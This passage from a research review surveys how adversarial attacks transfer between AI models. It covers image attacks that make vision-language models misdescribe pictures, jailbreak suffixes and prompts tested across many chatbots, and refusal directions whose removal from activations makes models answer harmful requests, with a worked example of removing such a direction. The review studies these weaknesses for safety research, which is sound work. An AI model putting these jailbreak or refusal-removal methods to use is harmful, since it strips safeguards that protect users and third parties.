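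The search method explains more of the gap than any of these factors. In the benchmark, the large improvement came from adding two source encoders and varying the image during the search. With the same two additions, VT-Attack, an older method that does not favour particular objects, also reached 64.3% on GPT-4o and 58.5% on Gemini 2.0 Flash.

Because Zhang and colleagues made both changes at once, their results on commercial models don't show which mattered more. Experiments by Yao and colleagues suggest that adding encoders alone helps little. Their attack compares changing regions of the altered image with those of the goal picture. When they replaced this with one fixed comparison, the success rate on GPT-5 fell from 78.6% to 22.8%, although the attack still used three encoders. A fixed comparison gives the search more opportunity to exploit details that matter only to the source encoders.

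The positive and negative findings are mostly compatible, because a simple attack on one encoder transfers poorly to systems with different encoders, while a search that varies both the image and the source encoders often succeeds. In the benchmark's stronger test, the result for GPT-5.4 is slightly higher than the one Yao and colleagues report for GPT-5, though the two studies define success differently.

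### Why false descriptions transfer more easily than jailbreaks

The image jailbreaks in the forty-model study almost never transferred, even though they had no limit on pixel changes and used as many as eight source models. By contrast, attacks that change how a model describes an image can succeed with only slight changes to each pixel when built against three encoders. The two conditions that Zhang and colleagues describe suggest a reason for this difference, though none of the studies above tests it directly.

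Every vision-language model must learn to turn its encoder's vectors for a picture of a horse into the word "horse", whatever coordinates its projector uses. If an altered picture of a piano makes the encoder produce vectors that indicate a horse, the projector and language model can process them as they would for a real picture of a horse. To get a false description, the attacker therefore has to mislead only the encoder, and encoders trained on similar pictures and captions are likely to represent horses in similar ways.

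A jailbreak must make a language model give an answer that its safety training discourages. Ordinary pictures rarely have this effect, so encoders don't have to learn a shared signal for it. The search for a jailbreak image may instead find vectors that make one language model more likely to comply when passed through its particular projector. Another system can respond differently to those vectors even if it handles all ordinary pictures the same way.

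The appearance of the altered images supports this explanation. Yao and colleagues took pictures of shoes that several attacks had altered to make models describe giraffes, and amplified the changes. The changes from their own attack and another successful one contained giraffe-like patterns. Those from Chain-of-Attack, which succeeded on GPT-5 in only 9.6% of cases, looked like meaningless noise. The successful attacks seem to work partly by adding a faint picture of the target object.

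The researchers also grouped altered images by a measure of how natural they were. The average success rate on GPT-5 was 14.7% in the least natural group and 52.3% in the most natural. The groups mixed images from different attacks, so some of this difference may come from other features of the better attacks. Recognisable content, such as the letter-like shapes in the image that Cui and colleagues built, may help jailbreaks transfer too.

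Another possible explanation is that searching through a whole vision-language model produces an attack too specific to that model, while searching through an encoder alone finds more general weaknesses. One comparison in the benchmark counts against this. An attack built through the whole of BLIP-2 made BLIP-2's descriptions wrong in 84.4% of cases, and did the same to Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL3 and Kimi-VL in 23% to 27% of cases. Three earlier attacks built against only a CLIP encoder succeeded in 22% to 32% of cases on the same three models. Searching through the whole model did not make transfer much worse when the goal was only a wrong description. But the transfer rates are low enough that ordinary mistakes could account for a large part of them, so the comparison is weak evidence.

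Attacks on descriptions are also easier because they usually build a new image for each pair of original and goal pictures and test it with one request, such as "Describe this image". The jailbreak images had to work on many requests, though the one from Cui and colleagues did and still transferred.

A direct test would use the same source models, budget and search method to build two sets of images, one to change a description and one to draw a harmful answer to a single request. Researchers could try both sets on the same targets and measure how much the images change each target's encoder output, projector output and reply. If the jailbreak images changed the encoder output as much as the description images did but rarely changed the reply, the projector or language model would be blocking the attack. If they barely changed the encoder output, the attack would have failed at the encoder.

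## Harmful prompts that work on several language models

Most research on whether two generative models share weaknesses uses text jailbreaks, since anyone who can type into a chatbot can try one. Researchers have known since 2023 that a single piece of text can jailbreak several language models, but they know less about how often this happens and what the models must have in common.

### Suffixes that seemed universal

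Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, claimed to be the first to reliably transfer automatically built jailbreaks across a wide range of models. They searched for a suffix, a short and mostly meaningless string that follows a harmful request and makes the model begin its reply by agreeing. They built two suffixes against two sizes of the open chatbot Vicuna, and a third against Vicuna and the open model Guanaco. They then tested the suffixes on five commercial models, using 388 other harmful requests.

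| Target model | No suffix | Suffix built on Vicuna and Guanaco | At least one of four suffixes works |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 29.1% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 | 0.0% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0.0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| PaLM-2 | 0.0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |

The fourth suffix in the last column joins the other three into one longer suffix. For PaLM-2, the researchers also drew eight replies to each prompt and counted a success if any was harmful. Counting a success when any of several attempts works is a fair measure of what a persistent attacker can achieve, but it overstates how well a single suffix transfers. If four suffixes each worked on 40% of requests, independently of one another, at least one would work on 87% of requests.

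Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's answers, which makes it a partial copy of GPT-3.5. Zou and colleagues suspected that this explained the high attack success rate on GPT-3.5, and they suggested testing the idea by training similar imitations of GPT-4 and Claude. The low rate on Claude 2 may also reflect a filter that seemed to block some requests before they reached the model. According to Schwinn and colleagues, developers soon updated some commercial models to resist these attacks, but outsiders cannot tell whether the models themselves became more robust.

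Meade, Patel and Reddy (2025) found much less transfer in *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*, first published in 2024 as *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*. They tested 13 open models, using the combinations of source models that had worked best for Zou and colleagues and building three suffixes for each. Transfer was poor and inconsistent, and depended on the target's safety training. Suffixes did not transfer to models trained on people's preferences between answers. They transferred more easily to models that had only learned to imitate example answers, and a suffix that worked on such a model usually worked on new kinds of request too. Two other attack methods they tried also failed to transfer to the preference-trained models.

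However, the preference-trained models were extremely hard to jailbreak even when Meade and colleagues built the suffix directly against them. As with the soft prompts that failed on their source models, these results therefore provide little evidence about whether models share weaknesses. Zou and colleagues had more success with a direct attack on Llama-2-7B-Chat, which also had preference training. Their suffix worked on 84% of new requests to that model.

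The two groups scored replies differently, which may explain some of the disagreement. Meade and colleagues used Llama-Guard, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, while Schwinn and colleagues describe the 2023 evaluation as simple string matching. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also had preference training, so such training does not rule out transfer, and Vicuna's resemblance to GPT-3.5 may matter more.

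### Ten thousand prompts on twenty models

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (also titled *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*), tested whether similarity between models predicts jailbreak transfer. They used 20 open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, which gives 380 ordered pairs of source and target models.

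For this part of the study, the researchers applied an existing collection of 33 jailbreak strategies to each of 313 harmful requests, for a total of 10,329 inputs. The strategies include role-play, appeals to authority, ciphers, rules about how the model must word its answer, and a few machine-generated suffixes. Every model answered every input ten times. GPT-4o-mini scored each answer from 0 for a safe or irrelevant reply to 1 for a harmful reply that fully helps the person asking.

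Angell and colleagues define two measures from the ten scores s₁ to s₁₀:

strength = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s₁₀) / 10

success = the largest of s₁, s₂, …, s₁₀

If a model refuses nine times and once gives a harmful answer scored 0.9, the jailbreak has a strength of 0.09 and a success of 0.9. The researchers measured strength on the source model and success on the target, and counted a success of at least 0.5 as a jailbreak. These measures suit an attacker who can test prompts thoroughly on an open model and needs only one harmful answer from the target.

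To score a pair of models, imagine drawing one prompt at random from those that jailbroke the target and one from those that did not. The score is the probability that the first prompt was stronger on the source model. It is 0.5 if strength on the source says nothing about the target, and 1 if it separates the two groups perfectly. (Statisticians call this the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC.)

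When Angell and colleagues report strong transfer between two models, they mean that results on one model are a good predictor of which prompts work on the other, not that most prompts transfer. Suppose 2,000 prompts are strong on the source model, and only the strongest 100 of them jailbreak the target. The score is then a perfect 1, although 95% of the strong prompts failed to transfer.

### Comparing models by their neighbours

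The researchers measured how similar two models are with a version of the nearest-neighbour comparison that Huh and colleagues used to study convergence. They recorded each model's internal vectors for 10,000 harmless prompts and listed each prompt's 100 nearest neighbours. The similarity score is the number of neighbour links found in both models divided by the number found in at least one.

A small example uses five prompts and only one nearest neighbour for each. The prompts ask for a soup recipe, a bread recipe, a history of bread, a poem about the sea and a song about the sea.

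| Prompt | Nearest neighbour in model A | Nearest neighbour in model B |
|---|---|---|
| Soup recipe | Bread recipe | Bread recipe |
| Bread recipe | Soup recipe | History of bread |
| History of bread | Bread recipe | Bread recipe |
| Sea poem | Sea song | Sea song |
| Sea song | Sea poem | Sea poem |

The models differ only on the bread recipe, which model A places closest to another recipe and model B places closest to another text about bread. Of the six distinct links across both models, four are shared, so their similarity is 4/6, or 0.67. In the real measurement, two unrelated models would score about 0.005, and few pairs scored above 0.5. A score of 0.5 means that the models share about 67 of every 100 neighbours.

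Using harmless prompts prevents two models from looking similar merely because they refuse the same requests. But Angell and colleagues took the vectors from a layer four-fifths of the way through each model because that depth best predicted transfer, which probably makes the relation look somewhat stronger than it would on a new set of models.

### Similar models failed on the same prompts

No pair of highly similar models had a low transfer score. Some dissimilar pairs had high scores, so models can fail on the same prompts without being similar by this measure. The relation was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters, where transfer rose fairly steadily with similarity.

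Only six of the models are that large, and three of them are 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama. Because the researchers averaged the two directions of transfer, the six models give 15 distinct pairs, four of which come from a single family. Models from one family often share training data, safety training and internal structure, any of which could explain why the same prompts work on them. The result for large models is suggestive, but it rests on very few independent comparisons.

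To test whether similarity causes transfer, Angell and colleagues made some models more alike. In each of three pairs of models from different families, they trained one model to imitate the other's answers to harmless requests, a process called distillation, while preserving the imitator's own refusals. The imitator never saw the other's responses to harmful requests. Similarity rose most for a Qwen model that imitated a larger Gemma model, from 0.28 to 0.42, or from about 44 to 59 shared neighbours in every 100.

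Transfer from the imitating model to the target model it imitated rose in all three pairs after the training. For the existing jailbreaks, this was because the imitating model had become a better guide to which prompts would work on the target. The prompts themselves were no more effective, since neither they nor the target had changed. The researchers then built new suffixes against each imitating model before and after its training, and those built afterwards succeeded more often on the target.

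This experiment is much better evidence of a cause than the comparison across 20 models, because the researchers changed the source model and measured the effect. It also supports what Zou and colleagues suspected about Vicuna and GPT-3.5. But imitation changes a model's style and behaviour along with its internal vectors, so the experiment does not prove that similar vectors make the attack transfer. Similarity jumped early in training and then levelled off, while transfer showed a different pattern. Angell and colleagues attribute the mismatch to measuring similarity at only one layer. Training the source model on a third model's harmless answers would be a useful control, to check whether transfer improves because the source imitates the target in particular.

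### How successful suffixes change a model's internal state

Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, looked for features that distinguish suffixes that transfer from those that do not. For each of four open models, they built 100 suffixes for each of 100 harmful requests, then tried each suffix on the other 99 requests to the same model, which gave 990,000 combinations per model. Most of their evidence therefore concerns transfer between requests, though they also ran one test of transfer between two models.

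Their analysis relies on the refusal direction, a direction in a model's internal vectors along which refusal strengthens or weakens. They measured how far each request pointed along this direction without the suffix, how far the suffix pushed the model away from it, and how far the suffix moved the model in all other directions combined. They also measured how similar in meaning each new request was to the one used to build the suffix.

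The push away from refusal was the most consistent predictor of success. Considered alone, a push one standard deviation larger multiplied the odds of a jailbreak by 3.6 to 35, depending on the model. Similarity in meaning explained at most 5% of the variation. Movement in the other directions helped on all four models when considered alone, but once the researchers controlled for the other features, its effect was small, and negative on two models.

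Suffixes built on Llama 3.2 worked on Qwen 2.5 more often than suffixes built on Qwen worked on Llama. Ball and colleagues describe Llama 3.2 as the more strongly safety-trained model. Suffixes that pushed further away from refusal were again more likely to work on Qwen. Too few suffixes transferred from Qwen to Llama for the researchers to identify any predictor of success. A similarity measure that gives the same value in both directions, like the one Angell and colleagues used, cannot predict this difference.

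Ball and colleagues also changed the suffix search on Llama 3.2 to reward a larger push. The best of six settings raised the success rate from 1.4% to 2.1%. In a much smaller test, rewarding movement in other directions raised it from 1.5% to 2.7%. When either reward was too large, the suffixes worked less well than before. These results support a causal role for both features, though nearly all attempts still failed.

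### How the judge affects the result

Angell and colleagues found that judges that count every non-refusal as a jailbreak considerably overestimate transfer. They chose a judge that also scores how useful the reply is. But that judge relies on a commercial model, and Schwinn and colleagues warn that such models may change over time, which makes results hard to compare or repeat.

Results also depend on how many replies a study samples per prompt. For nearly one prompt in five, the same model's ten replies included one with the lowest possible score and one with the highest, so a study that samples only one reply can easily miss a weakness. But taking the highest of ten scores also makes it more likely that a judge's mistake will count as a success. If a judge wrongly scores 2% of harmless replies as harmful, a prompt that never works has an 18% chance of at least one false success in ten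 attempts.

Judging errors of this kind can make models appear to share a weakness. Suppose a cipher makes two models produce confident nonsense, and the judge scores the nonsense as harmful. The prompt then appears to transfer, although neither model has given the attacker anything useful. Averaging over more replies would not remove this error, because the judge makes the same mistake each time.

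Ball and colleagues had a person review 2,000 of their judge's verdicts, and the two agreed on 98.65%. This agreement is more reassuring for models with many successful jailbreaks than for the modified search on Llama 3.2, where only 1–2% of attempts succeeded, about the same as the rate of disagreement.

A target model may also comply without any attack, in which case a jailbreak's success on it is weak evidence of a shared adversarial region. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) studies whether small models can help detect jailbreaks aimed at large ones. It illustrates transfer with a jailbreak for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that also drew an unsafe reply from OPT-125M, but OPT-125M is a small model with no safety training. Zou and colleagues found that asking Pythia-12B to begin its reply with agreement worked almost every time, as did their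 suffixes.

### From shared prompts to shared regions

These experiments show that language models often fail on the same inputs, especially when the models are similar. Angell and colleagues conclude that jailbreaks systematically exploit "shared representation spaces". Even if they are right, the models may not share a region of inputs like the one Tramèr and colleagues measured in digit classifiers.

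That region surrounds a single picture, but the 10,329 jailbreak prompts have no common starting point. A role-play prompt and a cipher can differ in every word, and there is no text halfway between them to test. Blending their vectors would not help, because each model has its own vectors and the blend would not be the same input for two models.

The number of dimensions can't be inferred from the number of successful strategies. If 20 of the 33 strategies work on two models, the cause could be 20 separate weaknesses or one tendency that all 20 exploit, such as following detailed instructions about how to answer. Many of the prompts are ordinary, readable English, and they may work on both models without exploiting a hidden pattern. For example, two models may fail on the same role-play prompt because both have learned to play a character when asked.

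Even the machine-made suffixes may work partly because they carry meaning. Zou and colleagues noticed that one of theirs contained a nearly readable instruction to restate the request in agreement, although the search had started from arbitrary text. Their suffixes tended to have more recognisable structure when they were built against more requests and models. Similarly, the most transferable jailbreak image contained shapes like letters. *Why do universal adversarial attacks work on large language models?* (2023) reports that the vectors of such strings lie close to those of the harmful text they were built to produce, and to those of other sentences with a similar meaning. It hypothesises that the model processes an apparently meaningless string as if it were meaningful text, but leaves open why such strings transfer between models.

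The similarity measure does not settle the matter either, because, like CKA, it stays the same when all of one model's vectors are rotated.

The experiment on Android apps showed that counting is possible with discrete inputs. Researchers could start from one request that two models refuse and look for small edits, each to a separate part of the text and each enough on its own to make both models comply. They would then have to test combinations of the edits, with a limit on how much of the text could change. The 100 suffixes that Ball and colleagues built for each request come closest to this, but they cannot be combined because they all occupy the same place after the request.

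Ball and colleagues' internal measurements also don't show how many directions are involved. Suffixes that look quite different can all push a model away from refusal, which suggests that one internal direction accounts for much of their effect. But the measurements combine movement in all other directions into a single length, so a suffix that moves the model along one of those directions can get the same value as one that moves it along hundreds.

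## How many dimensions have been measured inside language models

The closest counterpart to the 2017 measurement comes from research on a language model's activations, the vectors it computes for each token at each layer. Unlike text, activations are continuous, so researchers can change them by an exact amount in an exact direction. Most of this work concerns refusal, because switching refusal off has the same effect as a jailbreak.

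### One direction from two averages

In 2024 researchers reported that a single direction controlled refusal in 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. They found the direction by subtracting the average activations for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones.

Suppose an activation has three numbers. Two harmful requests produce (5, 2, 3) and (3, 2, 3), and two harmless ones produce (2, 0, 1) and (2, 2, 1). The averages are (4, 2, 3) and (2, 1, 1). Their difference is (2, 1, 2), which has a length of 3, so the refusal direction is r = (2, 1, 2)/3. The inner product of an activation with r measures how far the activation points towards refusal. This product is 6 and 4.67 for the harmful requests, and 2 and 2.67 for the harmless ones.

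Subtracting 6r, or (4, 2, 4), from the first harmful request's activation removes this direction and leaves (1, 0, −1), whose inner product with r is 0. If refusal depends only on r, the model now answers the request. Adding (2, 1, 2) to the harmless activation (2, 2, 1) gives (4, 3, 3), whose inner product with r is 5.67, so the model refuses a harmless request.

This method subtracts one average from another, so it returns only one direction even if several control refusal. Its success shows that one direction can be enough to control refusal, but it doesn't rule out others.

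### Cones of up to five dimensions

In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) replaced the averages with a gradient search. It looks for a direction that, when removed, makes the model answer harmful requests without changing its answers to harmless ones and, when added, makes it refuse harmless requests. These directions were more precise than the difference between averages. Removing that difference lowered scores on TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answering, and removing the new directions instead reduced this loss by an average of 40% across seven models.

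The researchers then looked for whole regions of such directions. They searched for orthogonal directions b₁ to b_N such that every combination

λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N, with no λ below zero,

also controls refusal. (They exclude the case where every λ is zero.) These combinations form a cone. A subspace would also include combinations with negative weights, which could work against one another. With two directions, the subspace is a whole plane and the cone is a quarter of it. With five, the cone is 1/32 of the subspace.

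To test each cone, Wollschläger and colleagues drew 256 random directions from it and measured how often removing each one jailbroke the model. They found cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, but more of the sampled directions had low success rates as the number of dimensions rose. In the smallest Gemma model, the cones' performance dropped considerably beyond four dimensions. Larger Qwen models supported cones with more dimensions, possibly because their activations are longer (5,120 numbers in the 14-billion-parameter model and 1,536 in the 1.5-billion one). The figure of five therefore depends on how much decline in success rate one accepts. The researchers also cannot rule out regions that their search missed.

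A five-dimensional cone does not necessarily mean five separate mechanisms. Suppose a single direction r controls refusal. Five directions orthogonal to each other can each lie 63 degrees from r, and subtracting enough of any one of them would weaken refusal. A classifier can have many adversarial directions around one gradient for the same geometric reason. Removing a direction is a stricter test than subtracting an arbitrary amount of it, because removal takes away only the activation's component along that direction. If the activation points along r, removing one of the five directions at a single layer takes away only a fifth of the refusal component.

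Wollschläger and colleagues found that removing one refusal direction can weaken another orthogonal to it in later layers. They therefore looked for representationally independent directions, meaning that removing either one leaves the cosine between the activations and the other unchanged at every layer. They found several, although success fell as they added more. In the smallest Gemma model, removing several together worked better than removing one, and removing four or more worked better than removing the original refusal direction. These independent directions are better evidence of multiple mechanisms than the cones are.

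The researchers also tested whether text can influence one of these independent directions. They built suffixes that suppressed it, and these jailbroke the model 36% of the time. But the search for suffixes also rewarded agreement with the request, so suppressing the direction may not fully explain the jailbreaks. The test also covered only one direction, not a whole cone.

### Eleven kinds of refusal

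A chatbot may decline a request that is dangerous, lacks necessary information, or assumes the chatbot has a body. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal, using 32 prompts that called for refusal and 32 harmless ones for each kind. In the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, the cosine between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and several pairs were nearly orthogonal.

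Steering the model by adding one of these directions to its activations nevertheless had similar effects for most of them. On Gemma, each of the 11 directions made the model refuse at least 92% of harmful requests and 93% of harmless requests. Joad and colleagues compare this to a single control knob. Rates this high could hide differences between the directions, though they also followed a similar trade-off at lower steering strengths. One exception was the direction for incomplete requests, which had almost no effect on a Qwen model's refusal rates.

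The 11 directions can differ and still have similar effects if they share a component. Suppose each direction combines one shared component with a private component of the same length, all at right angles to one another. Every pair then has a cosine of 0.5, and the set spans 11 dimensions, but steering along any direction also moves the activation along the shared component and makes the model refuse more. Joad and colleagues found evidence of such a structure using sparse autoencoders, which showed a small core of features common to all the kinds of refusal and a larger number of specialised ones. The specialised features affected how refusals were worded. For instance, steering with the direction for requests that treat the model as human produced refusals that stressed that it is not human.

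Removing the directions had much less uniform effects. Depending on the direction, removal stopped 1% to 74% of the refusals of harmful prompts on Qwen, 14% to 39% on Llama and 0% to 14% on Gemma. In the example above, removing one direction takes away only half of the shared component, whereas researchers can steer as strongly as they like. But removing a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 kinds stopped 70% to 87% of refusals across the three models, so removing one direction can still stop most refusals if the prompts used to compute it are varied enough.

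### A faster search on larger models

The search for cones takes hours even on a medium-sized model. *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (Winninger, 2026) describes a method that takes seconds on a laptop. The method trains a classifier to distinguish harmful from harmless requests by the activations they produce, then finds the directions in which the classifier's output changes fastest. The classifier gives these directions more weight in the next round, and the process repeats a few times.

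The table gives the share of harmful requests that each model answered harmfully after Winninger removed the leading directions.

| Model | None removed | One | Three | Five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion parameters | 1% | 77% | 75% | 96% |
| Qwen 3, 1.7 billion | 20% | 73% | 72% | 94% |
| Qwen 3, 4 billion | 2% | 52% | 83% | 92% |
| Qwen 3, 8 billion | 0% | 20% | 62% | 73% |
| Qwen 3, 14 billion | 0% | 6% | 17% | 19% |

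Removing several directions from the 8-billion-parameter model had a clear effect, while removing random ones had none. Five directions from the older cone search reached only 34% on the same model, so the estimated number of important dimensions depends on the search method. Winninger suggests that larger models encode refusal in more dimensions. The 14-billion-parameter result is consistent with this, but it could also mean that the search missed the important directions.

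The extra directions also failed Wollschläger and colleagues' second test for a refusal direction. On the 8-billion-parameter model, adding the first direction induced refusal. Adding the second did so for some requests but soon produced nonsense, and the other three had no clear effect. A direction that helps detect harmful requests may be a poor one for changing the model's behaviour. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions Within and Across Language Models?*, found that in three models from different families, the direction that best detected truthfulness was not the one that best steered it, and the same was true of sentiment.

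The Qwen 3 models also write out their reasoning before they answer, which complicates the count. In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) steered another reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-LLaMA-8B. They reversed refusal in 39% of cases when they kept the written reasoning fixed and in 70% when they removed it. Refusal in such models therefore depends partly on text the model has already written. *A Case Study of How Intuition and Reasoning Interact in Language Models* identifies three separable directions in GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger open model. They represent harmfulness, the mismatch between a prompt and the reasoning that follows it, and refusal.

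### How many activation dimensions an attacker needs

In *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, Fort (2023) measured something closer to an ordinary adversarial attack. Fort took a random text and changed the vectors that a model produces from its first tokens, before the rest of the network processes them. The changes were meant to make the model continue with an exact sequence of randomly chosen tokens.

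The longest sequence that an attacker can force half the time follows a simple rule:

t = κ × f × a / n.

Here a is the number of tokens whose vectors the attacker controls, f is the fraction of each vector's numbers that the attacker can change, and n is the number of texts on which the same change must work. The constant κ depends on the model, and is about 24 for the smallest Pythia model, whose vectors have 512 numbers. An attacker who controls one token's vector in that model can therefore dictate about 24 output tokens, or one for every 21 numbers. By the same rule, an attacker who controls a quarter of the vector could dictate about 6 tokens.

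Across eight models with 33 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the attacker needed 15 to 48 dimensions to control each output token. Fort explains this by comparing the number of bits in the input and output. Each dimension is a 16-bit number, and choosing one token from a vocabulary of about 50,000 also takes about 16 bits, so a perfectly efficient attack would need only one dimension per token. Replacing tokens in the text was far less effective. On the smallest Pythia model, the attacker had to replace about eight tokens to control one.

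Fort's figures resemble what Godfrey and colleagues measured in image classifiers, which is how much of the input an attacker must control. A lower figure means a more vulnerable model, unlike in the 2017 experiments, which counted the adversarial directions that worked.

### Why "five" and "25" cannot be compared

The studies differ in almost everything that affects a count of dimensions.

| Study | What the researchers changed | How they judged the result | Models per test | Size of change allowed | Result |
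|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tramèr and colleagues | Pixels of one picture | Loss to find directions, wrong label to confirm them | Two | Euclidean length 5 | 44 directions on the source, 25 of them on both |
| Wollschläger and colleagues | Activations, for many requests | Loss to find directions, answers and refusals to confirm them | One | The whole component along a direction, when removing it | Cones of up to 5 dimensions |
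| Joad and colleagues | Activations, for many requests | Refusal rates | One | Steering strength tuned for each model | 11 different directions with a shared component |
| Winninger | Weights, to remove directions from activations | Rate of harmful answers | One | All of the first direction, part of the others | Up to 5 directions helped, depending on the model |
| Fort | Activations of the first tokens | Exact output tokens | One | No stated limit | 15 to 48 dimensions needed per output token |

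The 25 directions apply to a single picture, and each picture has its own set. A refusal direction has to work on many requests, which is a much stricter condition. A model with a five-dimensional refusal cone could therefore have many more than five directions that make it comply with one request.

The 2017 count also depends on the perturbation budget, so the same model and picture could give 5 directions at one budget and 25 at a larger one. Removing a direction from an activation has no such budget, because the size of the change depends on how much of the activation lies along that direction.

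Even if the budgets matched, the number of dimensions in a model's activations would not give the number in its input. Text can produce only some of the possible activations, and many different prompts can move a model along the same internal direction. The five dimensions also describe one model at a time, while the 25 are shared by two models.

One search of preprints on the dimension of adversarial subspaces in language models found none that applied the 2017 method to a generative model. The search did not cover image generators or vision-language models, so such a measurement may exist.

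### Whether two models share refusal directions

Two language models use different internal coordinates, so researchers have to translate a direction from one before trying it in the other. *Universal Refusal Circuits Across LLMs* (Cristofano, 2026) reports that translated refusal directions weakened refusal in eight pairs of models, though it is a single-author preprint and one target is an anonymised internal model.

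Transfer is easier to explain between models with a common origin. Joad and colleagues cite evidence that refusal directions from a chat model also work on the base model it was trained from. Soft prompts, too, transferred mainly between models with a common origin.

Sadeghi and Becker ran a more cautious test on truthfulness and sentiment. They fitted a linear map between each pair of models on neutral text, then used it to transfer directions for detecting and steering each concept. The transferred detectors kept 81% to 91% of the advantage over chance that the target model's own detectors had. For example, if a target model's own detector ranks a true answer above a false one 90% of the time, a transferred detector that keeps 85% of this 40-point advantage does so 84% of the time.

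Steering directions kept less of their effect in 11 of 12 comparisons, but nine of the 12 were inconclusive by the study's criteria. If the pattern holds for refusal, two models could detect the same harmful requests, yet a change that stops one from refusing could affect the other differently. Their shared ability to detect harmful requests would then be weak evidence that they share a vulnerability.

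Transfer can also fail because the source direction is poor. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) compares refusal directions computed from prompts in different languages. Removing the English direction made the model comply with nearly all harmful requests in every language tested. Removing the Bashkir and Tajik directions raised compliance in English to only 6% and 33%, and had no measurable effect even in their own languages.

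These studies transfer individual directions, so even a clear success would not show how many dimensions two models share. A closer equivalent of the 2017 result would come from translating a whole refusal cone into a second model and counting how many independent directions still control refusal there.

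## Image generators and speech recognisers

Image generators and speech recognisers are easier to compare with the classifiers of 2017 than text chatbots are, because an attacker can change a picture or a recording in tiny steps. An attack may transfer to a second system because both contain the same trained part, such as the CLIP encoder in many vision-language models, or because both learned the same task from similar data. Image generators and speech recognisers also help researchers tell these two explanations apart.

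### A classifier and a generator with one encoder

*Adversarial examples for generative models* (Kos, Fischer and Song, 2017) describes attacks on two early kinds of generative model, the variational autoencoder (VAE) and a variant called the VAE-GAN. Both have an encoder, which compresses a picture into a shorter list of numbers (the latent vector), and a decoder, which rebuilds the picture from that list. For handwritten digits, the latent vector had 50 numbers. If two people sent latent vectors instead of pictures to save bandwidth, an attacker could give the sender a picture of a kitten that the receiver's decoder would turn into a request for money.

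The researchers compared three attacks. The first attached a classifier to the trained encoder and searched for changes to the input that fooled the classifier. The second searched for changes that made the rebuilt picture more like one the attacker had chosen. The third moved the input's latent vector towards that of the chosen picture.

On handwritten digits, the classifier attack made the classifier give the attacker's chosen label every time. But when the VAE-GAN reconstructed the altered pictures, many did not come out as the chosen digit, whereas almost all those from the latent-vector attack did. Kos and colleagues found that the classifier sometimes gives confident labels to latent vectors far from any in its training data, which the decoder cannot turn into a plausible digit. On photographs of house numbers, they found no setting at which the classifier attack worked.

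These conditions are unusually good for transfer from classifier to generator, because the two share an encoder and the attacker has full access to both. The attack still often failed, which suggests that a shared component is not enough and that the decoder must also respond to the altered vector as the classifier does.

### How latent diffusion works

Stable Diffusion and many other image generators are latent diffusion models. In training, an encoder first compresses a picture into a latent vector z₀. The training program then mixes this vector with random noise ε:

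z = √a × z₀ + √(1 − a) × ε.

The number a falls from 1 towards 0 over many steps, so later steps contain more noise. A denoising network takes the noisy vector z and the step number and estimates ε. Training reduces the squared error of this estimate.

Suppose one number in the latent vector is 2, the noise is −1 and a is 0.64. The noisy value is 0.8 × 2 − 0.6 × 1 = 1. If the network predicts the noise correctly, the recovered value is (1 + 0.6)/0.8 = 2, the original number. If it predicts 0, the recovered value is 1/0.8 = 1.25.

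To create a new picture, the model starts from pure noise, removes the guessed noise in steps and uses a decoder to turn the result into a full-size image. To edit an existing picture, it encodes the picture, adds a moderate amount of noise and removes it again, guided by a prompt. To imitate an artist, someone can also train the model further on a few of the artist's works. Editing and further training both begin by passing the existing pictures through the encoder. Pixel-space diffusion models have no such encoder and add and remove noise directly in the pixels.

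### Whether the encoder or the denoiser is weak

Artists can alter their pictures slightly before publishing them so that a generator edits or imitates them badly, which technically makes the artist the attacker. AdvDM, one of the first methods, searches for a change that makes the denoising network's guesses as wrong as possible. Glaze, the most popular tool, attacks the encoder instead, according to *Pixel is a Barrier* (Xue and Chen, 2024), though its code is not public. A third method, Mist, does both.

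Xue and Chen had full access to three latent-space and three pixel-space models, and attacked each by altering pictures to raise its denoising error. They then had each model edit the altered pictures and measured the results by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which is higher when a set of pictures looks less like a reference set. The table gives the results when each pixel value could change by at most 16/255.

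| Model | Type | FID, unaltered pictures | FID, altered pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Latent | 44 | 225 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Latent | 45 | 226 |
| DiT | Latent | 131 | 220 |
| Guided Diffusion | Pixel-space | 109 | 110 |
| DeepFloyd IF, stage 1 | Pixel-space | 186 | 188 |
| DeepFloyd IF, stage 2 | Pixel-space | 85 | 86 |

Xue and Chen attribute this pattern to the encoder. They cite earlier measurements in which the change in the latent vector was up to ten times as large as the change in the pixels. The design of the denoising network does not explain the pattern, because DiT uses a transformer and Stable Diffusion a convolutional network, and both were vulnerable. A denoising network is also trained to remove noise of every strength, so a small extra disturbance in its input should do little harm. If Xue and Chen are right, even AdvDM, which targets the denoiser,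 succeeds mainly because the encoder enlarges the change before it reaches the denoiser.

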